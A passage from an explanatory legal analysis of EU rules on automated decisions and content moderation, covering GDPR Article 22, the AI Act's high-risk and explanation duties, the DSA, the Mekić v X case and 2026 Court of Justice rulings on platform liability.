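A company can produce such a counterfactual explanation for a black box by changing the input and running the model again, so the judgment doesn't force companies to use interpretable models. But, as with a flagged post, a counterfactual may include only one of several changes that would each have led to a different result.

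The words "actually applied" also suggest that an explanation has to be faithful. If a language model writes a sensible reason that had no influence on the score, the customer still doesn't know which procedure the company applied. The Court did not discuss explanations written by language models, but a company that relies on them would have to show that the stated reasons match the model's behaviour.

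Companies often refuse to explain scores because they consider the method a trade secret. Under the judgment, they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the customer's interests against theirs and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would endanger trade secrets, and the Court found such a blanket rule incompatible with the GDPR. Letting a judge see information withheld from the customer could also help where full disclosure would teach fraudsters how to avoid detection.

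Together, the two cases protect people better than the wording of Article 22 suggests. Someone whose application fails because of a decisive score can ask the company that produced the score for the real reasons behind it. The protection is weaker where a score influences an employee's judgement without determining it, because Article 22 then doesn't apply.

### The proposed change to Article 22

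As of early December 2026, the original wording of Article 22 is still in force. The European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

The proposal would rewrite the right not to be subject to automated decisions as a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also relax the exception for contracts. At present, a lender that could just as well have a person assess loan applications may struggle to show that an automated decision is "necessary". Under the proposal, the lender could rely on the exception even if a person could make the decision, although applicants could still ask for human intervention afterwards.

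EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that this would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In doubtful cases, a prohibition requires the company to show that an exception applies, whereas a general permission encourages it to treat automated decisions as normal.

The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, at first seemed to agree with the critics. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed their first compromise text because it appeared to remove the changes to the structure of Article 22. On 1 June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026) reported that the member states had moved closer together on most of the GDPR amendments. It listed trade secrets, cookies and cyber incident reporting as open issues, but not Article 22. Many member states had complained,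 however, that the Commission had not assessed its proposal's impact, especially on fundamental rights.

A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), brought back part of the change. Its introductory recitals again describe Article 22 as a right, but the draft also appears to keep the Commission's looser test for contracts, which would let a company automate a decision even if a person could make it. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should use the least intrusive one.

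Negotiations stalled that summer. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reported that the text was taken off the agenda of a meeting where the governments' representatives were due to approve it, leaving the matter to the Irish presidency. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the governments agreed on their position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

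Neither that article nor White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions Article 22 in describing the October agreement. The June draft is therefore a clue to the governments' position on automated decisions, but the final text may differ. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and the two sides can negotiate a common text only after that. Until they adopt one, organisations have to follow Article 22 as the Court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

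### Automated decisions by the police

The Law Enforcement Directive, rather than the GDPR, applies when the police process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes.

Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions that EU or national law authorises with appropriate safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention, so the police can't rely on a contract or on consent. Article 11 also bans profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or political opinions.

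Parliaments can therefore permit automated police decisions, but a police force can't introduce them on its own authority. Suppose a force uses software to decide which reports of illegal images its officers open first. Sorting the reports probably isn't a decision with a significant effect on a suspect. But if the software automatically put a suspect on a watch list that led to border searches, the force would need a law that authorised this and provided safeguards.

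The directive gives suspects selected by the police weaker rights to information than the GDPR gives, for example, customers rejected by a phone company. Its right of access doesn't include meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and states can restrict access to keep suspects from learning of an investigation. The passenger-data judgment partly makes up for this by requiring that a judge be able to examine how the program reached its result.

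### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. The section on law enforcement covers systems that the police, or others acting for them, intend to use for these purposes:

- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- lie detection and similar tests
- evaluating how reliable evidence is
- assessing a person's risk of offending or reoffending, as long as the assessment doesn't rest solely on profiling, or assessing personality traits or past criminal behaviour
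- profiling people while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crimes

A separate section on migration and border control includes systems that assess the security risk posed by people entering the EU.

The list covers intended uses, so the same model can be high-risk in one setting and not in another. A classifier that only estimates whether a picture shows child abuse does not profile a person. If the police combined that score with a suspect's messages and contacts to estimate how dangerous the suspect was, they would be profiling the suspect, and the system would be high-risk.

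A system with a listed use can fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares a human assessment. This exception never applies to systems that profile people. A provider that relies on the exception must document its reasoning before selling the system, and the European Union's amending regulation keeps this duty but simplifies registration.

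Content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so a platform's classifier can remove millions of posts without being high-risk, even if the consequences for some users are serious. In 2023, the European Parliament wanted to add very large social media platforms' recommender systems, which choose the posts users see, but the final Act left them out. The usual explanation is that the DSA already required those platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their algorithms.

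The 2026 amendment follows the same approach. When an AI system is part of a very large platform, authorities are to look first at the risk assessments, countermeasures and audits required under the DSA. The Commission also supervises these systems under the AI Act so that it can coordinate enforcement of both laws.

This division of labour avoids two sets of similar paperwork, but it also means that the AI Act's detailed requirements for human oversight and its right to explanation don't cover ordinary content moderation.

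### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put their name on them, to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. Deployers are the organisations that use the systems, such as police forces or banks. Providers must supply instructions that explain how accurate a system is, which circumstances can cause errors and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

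The instructions must also describe features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the Act doesn't require every system to be able to give reasons for each result. A provider could comply with an opaque model if it gave deployers good enough information to judge what a score means. For example, it could show that the system was right in 80 percent of cases with a certain score, and warn that the figure falls to 60 percent for speakers of a particular dialect.

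Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, although the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggests that awareness alone may not prevent people from adopting a system's bias.

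For systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces, Article 14 generally requires at least two qualified people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend it if it appears dangerous, and normally keep its automatic logs for at least six months. An investigator can find the system's score in the logs, but may also need the version of the model that produced the score to find out why it was given.

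Deployers of an AI system with a use listed in Annex III of the AI Act must tell people if it makes or helps make decisions about them. Police forces instead follow the information rules in the Law Enforcement Directive, which allow more secrecy.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by most Annex III systems a right to an explanation. The right applies if a deployer's decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

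Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies to decisions based on a system's output even if an employee made the final choice, so a deployer can't avoid it by adding a reviewer. In other respects it is narrower. It covers only listed uses and doesn't apply where other EU rules already provide the same right or where the law restricts disclosure, as it often does in police work.

The Act doesn't specify how deeply a deployer has to explain the model. An answer such as "The system rated you as high-risk, and the officer relied mainly on that rating" describes the system's role and a main element of the decision, but not what caused the rating. If courts accept such answers, Article 86 will add little for people who want to challenge an opaque score. Courts may instead follow the Dun & Bradstreet judgment and require deployers to explain how the person's data affected the result.

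The 2026 amendment also makes it easier to test opaque systems for bias. A company often can't tell whether its system treats ethnic groups differently unless it knows which group people belong to, and the GDPR strictly limits the use of such data. A new Article 4a allows providers and deployers to use sensitive data for this purpose if doing so is strictly necessary and no other data would be enough. They must protect the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article doesn't require anyone to run such tests, but it also covers systems that aren't high-risk, so it could help a platform compare its error rates across religious groups.

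### When the duties begin

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation postponed them by 16 months because technical standards were late and member states had not set up the necessary authorities in time.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crimes solely from profiling or personality traits | 2 February 2025 |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, though its effect is uncertain |
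| Articles 13, 14 and 26 for uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns organisations against treating the amendment as a general pause. The GDPR, for example, still applies in full to automated decisions, whether or not the AI Act's requirements have taken effect.

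The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because the delay covers only the first three sections of the Act's third chapter. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in one of those sections, so until December 2027 a deployer can argue that it doesn't yet have a high-risk system to explain. Someone seeking an explanation can reply that their case concerns a use listed in Annex III, and that the legislators chose not to postpone Article 86.

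If a system is already on the market when the Act's high-risk rules take effect, the rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The amendment extends this exemption to new copies of the same model, provided that at least one copy was lawfully on the market or in use before the deadline. A bank could therefore install an old, unchanged credit-scoring product in 2029 without triggering the rules. It is less clear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change.

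Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A police force that introduces a profiling tool in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the AI Act's rules on transparency and oversight apply. In the meantime, people it flags would have to rely on the Law Enforcement Directive and their right to an effective remedy.

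## EU law on automated content moderation

The main EU law on content moderation is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since 17 February 2024. It doesn't require a person to make, or even see, a platform's first decision about a post. A classifier can remove a video or hide an account by itself if the platform gives the user reasons and discloses the automation. The DSA requires human involvement only once the user complains. The AI Act's rules on human oversight don't change this, because the Act doesn't treat content moderation as high-risk.

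### Terms and reasons

Article 14 of the DSA requires platforms to describe in their terms the restrictions they may impose and how they moderate content, including their use of algorithms and human review. Platforms must also apply these restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for users' fundamental rights. Users can learn from the terms in advance that a platform uses both software and human reviewers, but usually not which will assess a particular post.

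If the platform restricts a post because it is illegal or breaks the terms, Article 17 requires a statement of reasons. This applies to removals, demotions, lost advertising income and account suspensions. The user must receive the statement no later than when the restriction takes effect, and it must state:

- what the restriction is and, where relevant, how long it lasts and where it applies
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
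- whether the platform used automated means to find the content or to make the decision
- which law or rule the content broke, and why
- how the user can challenge the decision

The main exceptions are deceptive commercial content posted in bulk (such as spam), users whose contact details the platform doesn't have, and removals ordered by an authority.

The list in Article 17 doesn't mention harm scores, thresholds or the words that raised a score. If a classifier removes the street-fight video, the platform could probably comply by saying that its automated system found graphic violence and citing the rule against it, without knowing which part of the video caused the high score. But Article 17 also requires reasons to be as precise as reasonably possible and to let the user challenge the decision effectively. A user banned for child sexual exploitation should therefore at least learn which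 post led to the ban.

Borderline content may fall outside Article 17. A platform that demotes a post it considers lawful and within its rules can argue that it doesn't have to give the author a statement of reasons. The author can reply that a type of content isn't fully compatible with the platform's terms if they single it out for demotion. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, but only in general terms, so authors wouldn't learn why a particular post was demoted.

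The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, took the view in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) that platforms may automate first moderation decisions. It reasoned that Article 17 of the DSA implies this by requiring platforms to disclose when they do so. TikTok therefore doesn't break the DSA merely by removing most violating uploads without human review.

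### Complaints and suspensions

Article 20 requires platforms to give users at least six months to complain to them, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Small companies are generally exempt from this duty.

Article 20(6) of the DSA requires platforms to have suitably qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids making those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". Griffin and Stallman take this to mean that people must supervise the system but need not review every complaint. A stricter reading, that software alone may not decide any complaint, fits the wording better because the article refers to the decisions and not to the system as a whole. Even under that reading, a platform could give its staff twenty seconds per complaint and argue that it had complied, because the DSA sets no minimum review time.

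A complaint is most useful when the user can add facts that the classifier didn't have. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users submit explanations or evidence with their appeals.

Under Article 23 of the DSA, a platform must warn users who frequently post manifestly illegal content before it suspends them, and must judge each case individually. It must consider how many illegal items the user posted, what share of their posts these made up, how serious they were and, if possible, what the user intended. Three illegal posts out of ten should therefore count for more than three out of 10,000, whereas a simple strike system would treat both users alike. In its draft, the EDPB welcomed these safeguards because they would prevent automated decisions in such cases. Platforms may set stricter rules for serious crimes such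 as child sexual abuse.

### Independent dispute bodies

A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21. National regulators certify these bodies, which must normally decide within 90 days. Users pay little or nothing, and a platform that loses pays the body's fees. The platform must cooperate in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind it. Users can also go to court at any time.

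The 52 percent overturn rate that eucrim reported for these bodies covers only disputed decisions, so it can't serve as an estimate of how often platforms are wrong overall. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 30,000 of them by mistake. If users take one in 100 of the mistaken removals to a dispute body, but only one in 3,500 of the correct ones, the body receives 300 justified complaints and about 277 unjustified ones. It then overturns 52 percent of the decisions it reviews, although only 3 percent of all removals were mistakes. The rate also doesn't show how many posts were restored, since platforms can ignore the body's decisions.

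The figure shows that the platforms' own procedures leave many errors uncorrected. However, users can go to a dispute body without complaining to the platform first, so not every overturned decision had already passed an internal review.

### Duties for the whole system

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. At least once a year, these platforms must assess the risks their services pose to society, and they must take reasonable measures to reduce them. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights such as free expression and privacy. The platforms must examine how their moderation and recommender systems affect these risks, and independent auditors check whether they comply.

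A platform therefore can't treat wrongful removals as a harmless side effect of catching more illegal posts. If its classifier wrongly removes ten times as many posts in Maltese as in German, the platform should assess the risk to free expression and equal treatment, even if few Maltese speakers complain. This duty comes closest to putting into practice Douek's proposal to oversee systems instead of single posts. But the DSA sets no maximum error rate and no limit on how many wrongful removals are acceptable to prevent one harmful post from spreading.

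### Mekić v X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist with over 20,000 followers on X, had to go to court to get the platform's reasons for restricting his account. On 11 October 2023, he posted about the privacy implications of a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse that could require online services to scan for abuse material. Two days later, he shared a newspaper article he had written about the Commission's campaign for the proposal. Other users then told him they had trouble finding him on X. The platform had removed his account from its search suggestions without telling him.

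*Shadowbanned on X*, a case note by van de Kerkhof and Goanta (2024), describes Mekić's correspondence with X. He wrote on 13 October to ask whether X had restricted his account, and two days later X replied that it was reviewing his request. On 14 November it told him that its automated systems look for posts associated with child sexual exploitation and can temporarily restrict accounts. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) describes this as a generic statement that neither confirmed nor denied a restriction on Mekić's own account. X did not confirm until 12 January 2024, three months after his first email, that the post of 11 October had triggered a restriction, which it had lifted after a review.

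The system had linked criticism of a law against child abuse material to child abuse. X didn't explain what in the post had caused this, but a classifier that reacts to words about abuse regardless of context could easily make such a mistake.

Mekić had meanwhile sued X without a lawyer, using a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. He asked for $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the time X had restricted his account.

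On 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken its contract with Mekić. X argued that he could still use its most important features and that its terms allowed it to limit access. The court found it unfair that X could suspend a paid service at any time without giving a reason. It also noted that his followers were a tiny fraction of X's roughly 64 million users, so it mattered whether other people could find him. The automated search for abuse material did not justify the restriction, because his post contained no such material.

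X also argued that Article 17 of the DSA did not apply because it had restricted the whole account, not just a post. The court disagreed. X's messages had not properly explained the restriction, the facts behind it, its legal basis or how to challenge it. X objected that explaining so many decisions would be a disproportionate burden, but the court held that compliance is especially important for large platforms.

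The court did not order X to give Mekić a statement of reasons, because he had learned X's reasons during the proceedings. According to Van de Kerkhof and Goanta, it also declined to formally declare that X had violated Article 17, for the same reason. It awarded him the $1.87 and ordered X to give him a proper point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

A day earlier, the same court had ruled on Mekić's requests for his personal data under the GDPR. Golunova (2024) reports in *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA* that X had to provide the data or pay €4,000 a day. Mekić had also asked for any "blacklists" on which he appeared. X denied that such lists existed. The court thought it reasonable to assume that they did, but found that he had not provided enough evidence. A user can thus fail to prove a restriction because the company holds the necessary records.

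The dispute over the data continued until 14 April 2026, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give extensive access to it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Dutch Court Orders X (Twitter) to Disclose AI Profiling Data to User*, adds that this includes the profiling information behind the restriction. If so, the GDPR can give users more than the DSA does. A statement of reasons contains the platform's own account of its decision, while the underlying data may let the user check whether that account is true, although Mekić had to wait two and a half years for this ruling.

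The case also cast doubt on how X describes its moderation. Van de Kerkhof and Goanta report that X prides itself on an "artisanal" approach that always keeps a human in the loop, and that it submitted to the DSA's public database only decisions made without automation. However, X's defence in court relied on the fact that an automated system had wrongly restricted Mekić.

Mekić's followers could detect the restriction by searching for his name. Leerssen points out that demotion in a feed is much harder to prove, because a post can also lose its audience for ordinary reasons. For these cases, he sees a greater role for regulators, auditors and researchers with access to the platform's data.

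### The Ghent ruling against Meta

Leerssen reports that a court in Ghent awarded Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, €27,279.03 in damages because Meta had wrongly reduced his visibility without telling him. The events took place before the DSA applied, so the court relied on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

Mekić asked only for part of his subscription fee, so the difference between the two awards doesn't show that the GDPR is more generous than the DSA. The Amsterdam court did not have to decide what lost reach is worth to someone who doesn't pay for an account, or whether a user can get damages merely because a platform kept a justified restriction secret.

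### When moderation falls under Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR can make a solely automated decision with serious effects unlawful from the start, whereas the DSA's complaint rules apply only after a decision. The EDPB adopted its final guidance on how the two laws interact on 17 September 2026. The guidance isn't binding on courts, but data protection authorities are likely to follow it.

Under the 2025 draft, a removal is "solely" automated if nobody is involved, if the human involvement isn't meaningful, or if the reviewer "draws strongly" on the system's recommendation. The EDPB took the last phrase from the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores.

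The decision must also affect someone significantly. According to the draft, some removals of allegedly illegal content could meet this condition, and suspensions for misuse probably would. Closing an account that someone's business depends on would very likely qualify, while removing a duplicate comment hardly would.

Ranking can also count as a decision. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) does not rule out that showing someone particular content through a recommender system falls under Article 22, notably if the consequences are serious. The draft gave housing and job offers as examples. A person who never sees suitable jobs may lose income, although nobody has formally rejected them. These examples concern people who view ranked content, but the Ghent ruling shows that a court may also accept complaints from people whose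 posts are demoted.

If Article 22 applies, the platform must rely on one of its exceptions. Businesses objected to this during the public consultation, to which companies and their associations sent 18 of the 33 responses. According to the EDPB's report on the consultation (2026), the final guidelines state that content moderation is a substantial public interest and that the DSA provides suitable safeguards for users, which Article 22 requires of any law that authorises automated decisions.

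Posts often reveal sensitive information, such as a person's religion or political opinions. Article 22 of the GDPR allows automated decisions based on such data only with suitable safeguards, and only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. Few people would consent to having their own posts removed, so recognising a substantial public interest helps platforms.

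However, the EDPB made this change in the section on notices, which users submit to report illegal content. Most automated removals begin with the platform's own classifier, and for those the draft told platforms to check whether EU or national law authorised the decision. Such a law is even harder to find for lawful content that only breaks a platform's rules. The platform might instead argue that the decision is necessary for its contract with the user, but it would then have to offer human intervention.

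### Terrorist content and child abuse material

Stricter rules apply to some kinds of illegal content. Under the Terrorist Content Regulation, which has applied since June 2022, national authorities can order a platform to remove terrorist content within one hour. The platform has little time for its own review, but an authority has already assessed the content.

If an authority finds that a platform is exposed to terrorist content, the platform must also take its own measures. Authorities can't force it to use automated tools, but if it uses them, Article 5 requires effective safeguards, particularly human oversight and verification, so that it doesn't remove lawful material. This goes further than the DSA's rules on first decisions because someone has to check the results. But it doesn't clearly require a person to approve every removal in advance, so a platform could argue that checking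 samples is enough.

The EU regulation on terrorist content online does not count material published for journalism, education, art or research as terrorist content. This distinction is often difficult for classifiers because a news report and a propaganda video can contain the same footage. Platforms must keep removed material for six months so that they can restore it if a complaint succeeds.

The strictest rule on child sexual abuse material concerns private messages. EU privacy law generally forbids messaging services to scan them, but a temporary regulation from 2021 allowed companies to look for abuse material voluntarily. A person had to confirm previously unknown images and suspected attempts to groom a child before the company reported them to the police or child protection organisations. Companies could report copies of known images without this confirmation. Such copies are found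 by hash matching, which is much less likely to be wrong than the classifiers used to detect new images and grooming.

This safeguard would not have protected Mark, the father Google reported over photos for his son's doctor. His photos were in a cloud backup, not a message, and a Google employee had confirmed the flag anyway.

The EU extended the temporary regulation in 2024, but only until 3 April 2026. Scanning private messages after that date requires a further extension or a permanent law. The Commission's May 2022 proposal for a permanent law, which Mekić criticised, included orders that would compel services to scan. In November 2025, the member states agreed on a negotiating position that dropped compulsory scanning but kept voluntary scanning.

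Article 18 of the DSA requires platforms to tell the police if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It doesn't require a person to confirm the suspicion first. But as the EDPB's draft noted, the DSA gives platforms no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

### The 2026 judgment on algorithms and liability

The DSA allows automated moderation, and a recent judgment may push platforms to use more of it. *The Algorithm, Singular* (Hof, 2026) gives the example of a post that falsely accuses you of running a scam and that a platform's feed shows to 100,000 people. Traditionally, the platform owed you no damages if it didn't know the post was illegal and removed it after you complained. Article 6 of the DSA contains this exemption for hosting services, and Article 8 forbids states to make them monitor everything they store.

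The exemption protects only services that play a neutral role. On 16 June 2026, the Court of Justice decided how this requirement applies to algorithms in two joined French cases, C-188/24 and C-190/24. One concerned pornographic websites and the other Coyote, an app that warns drivers about roadside checks. Coyote's algorithm combines drivers' reports, filters out unreliable ones and sends the result to other users.

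According to the CJEU's press release *Information society services* (2026), a service controls content if it uses an algorithm to determine "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" people see it. A service with such control loses the exemption even if it doesn't know about the content, so it can't defend itself by saying that no employee saw the post.

Lawyers disagree about how many platforms this affects. The law firm De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* supports a narrow reading, under which a service may still use an algorithm to categorise and index content so that people can find it. The service loses the exemption only if the algorithm also determines, in the service's own interest, what spreads. The Court left the French court to decide whether Coyote's algorithm does this.

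By contrast, FitzGerald (2026) argues in *Zombie Formalism in Luxembourg* that the ruling, taken at face value, "eviscerates" the exemption. Hof thinks the alarmed reading may be right, but stresses that national courts and regulators still have to apply the judgment and may read it more broadly or narrowly.

The narrow reading would protect a keyword search or a chronological list of posts. It would give much less protection to the largest platforms, which select posts for their feeds to keep people watching, a clear case of ranking in the service's own interest. The judgment interprets an older directive, but the DSA kept the exemption largely unchanged.

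Removing or demoting harmful posts also affects what people see. Under Article 7 of the DSA, platforms don't lose the liability exemption solely because they search for illegal content in good faith or take the steps needed to comply with the law. This should protect a platform that uses a classifier to find terrorist propaganda. It is less clear whether Article 7 protects a platform that demotes lawful borderline content under its own policy.

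In *When Hosting Becomes Doing*, Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca (2026) see a conflict between the neutrality that the liability exemption requires and the DSA's duties for very large platforms. A company that adjusts its ranking to reduce risks to society, as Article 35 may require, is no longer a passive intermediary. Article 7 may resolve the conflict for those adjustments, but not for the rest of the ranking, which the company designs for its own purposes.

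Losing the exemption doesn't automatically make a platform liable. As Baneke and colleagues explain, the person harmed still needs a claim under national or EU law. But the platform could no longer defeat that claim by showing it hadn't known about the post. Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* adds that such a platform also loses the protection against general monitoring duties, so a state could order it to screen every upload, which no platform could do without automation.

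Conventus Law describes a choice between aggressive automated moderation, which may remove too much, and considerable legal risk. Under the formula for the best threshold, if a wrongful removal is four times as bad for a platform as a missed harmful post, the platform should remove posts that score above 0.8. If liability makes each missed post four times as bad as before, the threshold falls to 0.5. In the earlier example with 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless posts, this would remove another 200 harmful posts but also another 1,700 harmless ones. In *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability*, EFF's Schmon (2026) likewise warns of collateral damage to free expression.

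Platforms could also leave a doubtful post up but stop recommending it until someone has reviewed it, or offer a feed that shows the newest posts first. Pausing recommendations would prevent some removals but lead to more demotions that users struggle to detect.

Two other judgments increase the pressure on platforms by limiting their exemption from liability. In *Russmedia*, from December 2025, a stranger posted a fake advertisement that presented a woman as offering sexual services. The Romanian marketplace removed it within an hour, but copies had already spread. The Court of Justice held that the exemption doesn't protect a platform from its duties under the GDPR, and that the marketplace should have checked for such sensitive data before publication. In July 2026, the Court decided that Google could not rely on the exemption for YouTube channels with which it shares revenue after examining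 their content. That ruling could discourage human review, because a company that examines a channel closely before entering a partnership may become liable for what the channel publishes.

Article 91 of the DSA requires the Commission to evaluate the law and report on it by 17 November 2027. EU legislators could use that review to define more precisely which kinds of ranking cause a platform to lose its exemption, and state whether reducing the reach of harmful content is one of them. Until they change the law, national courts must apply the judgment.
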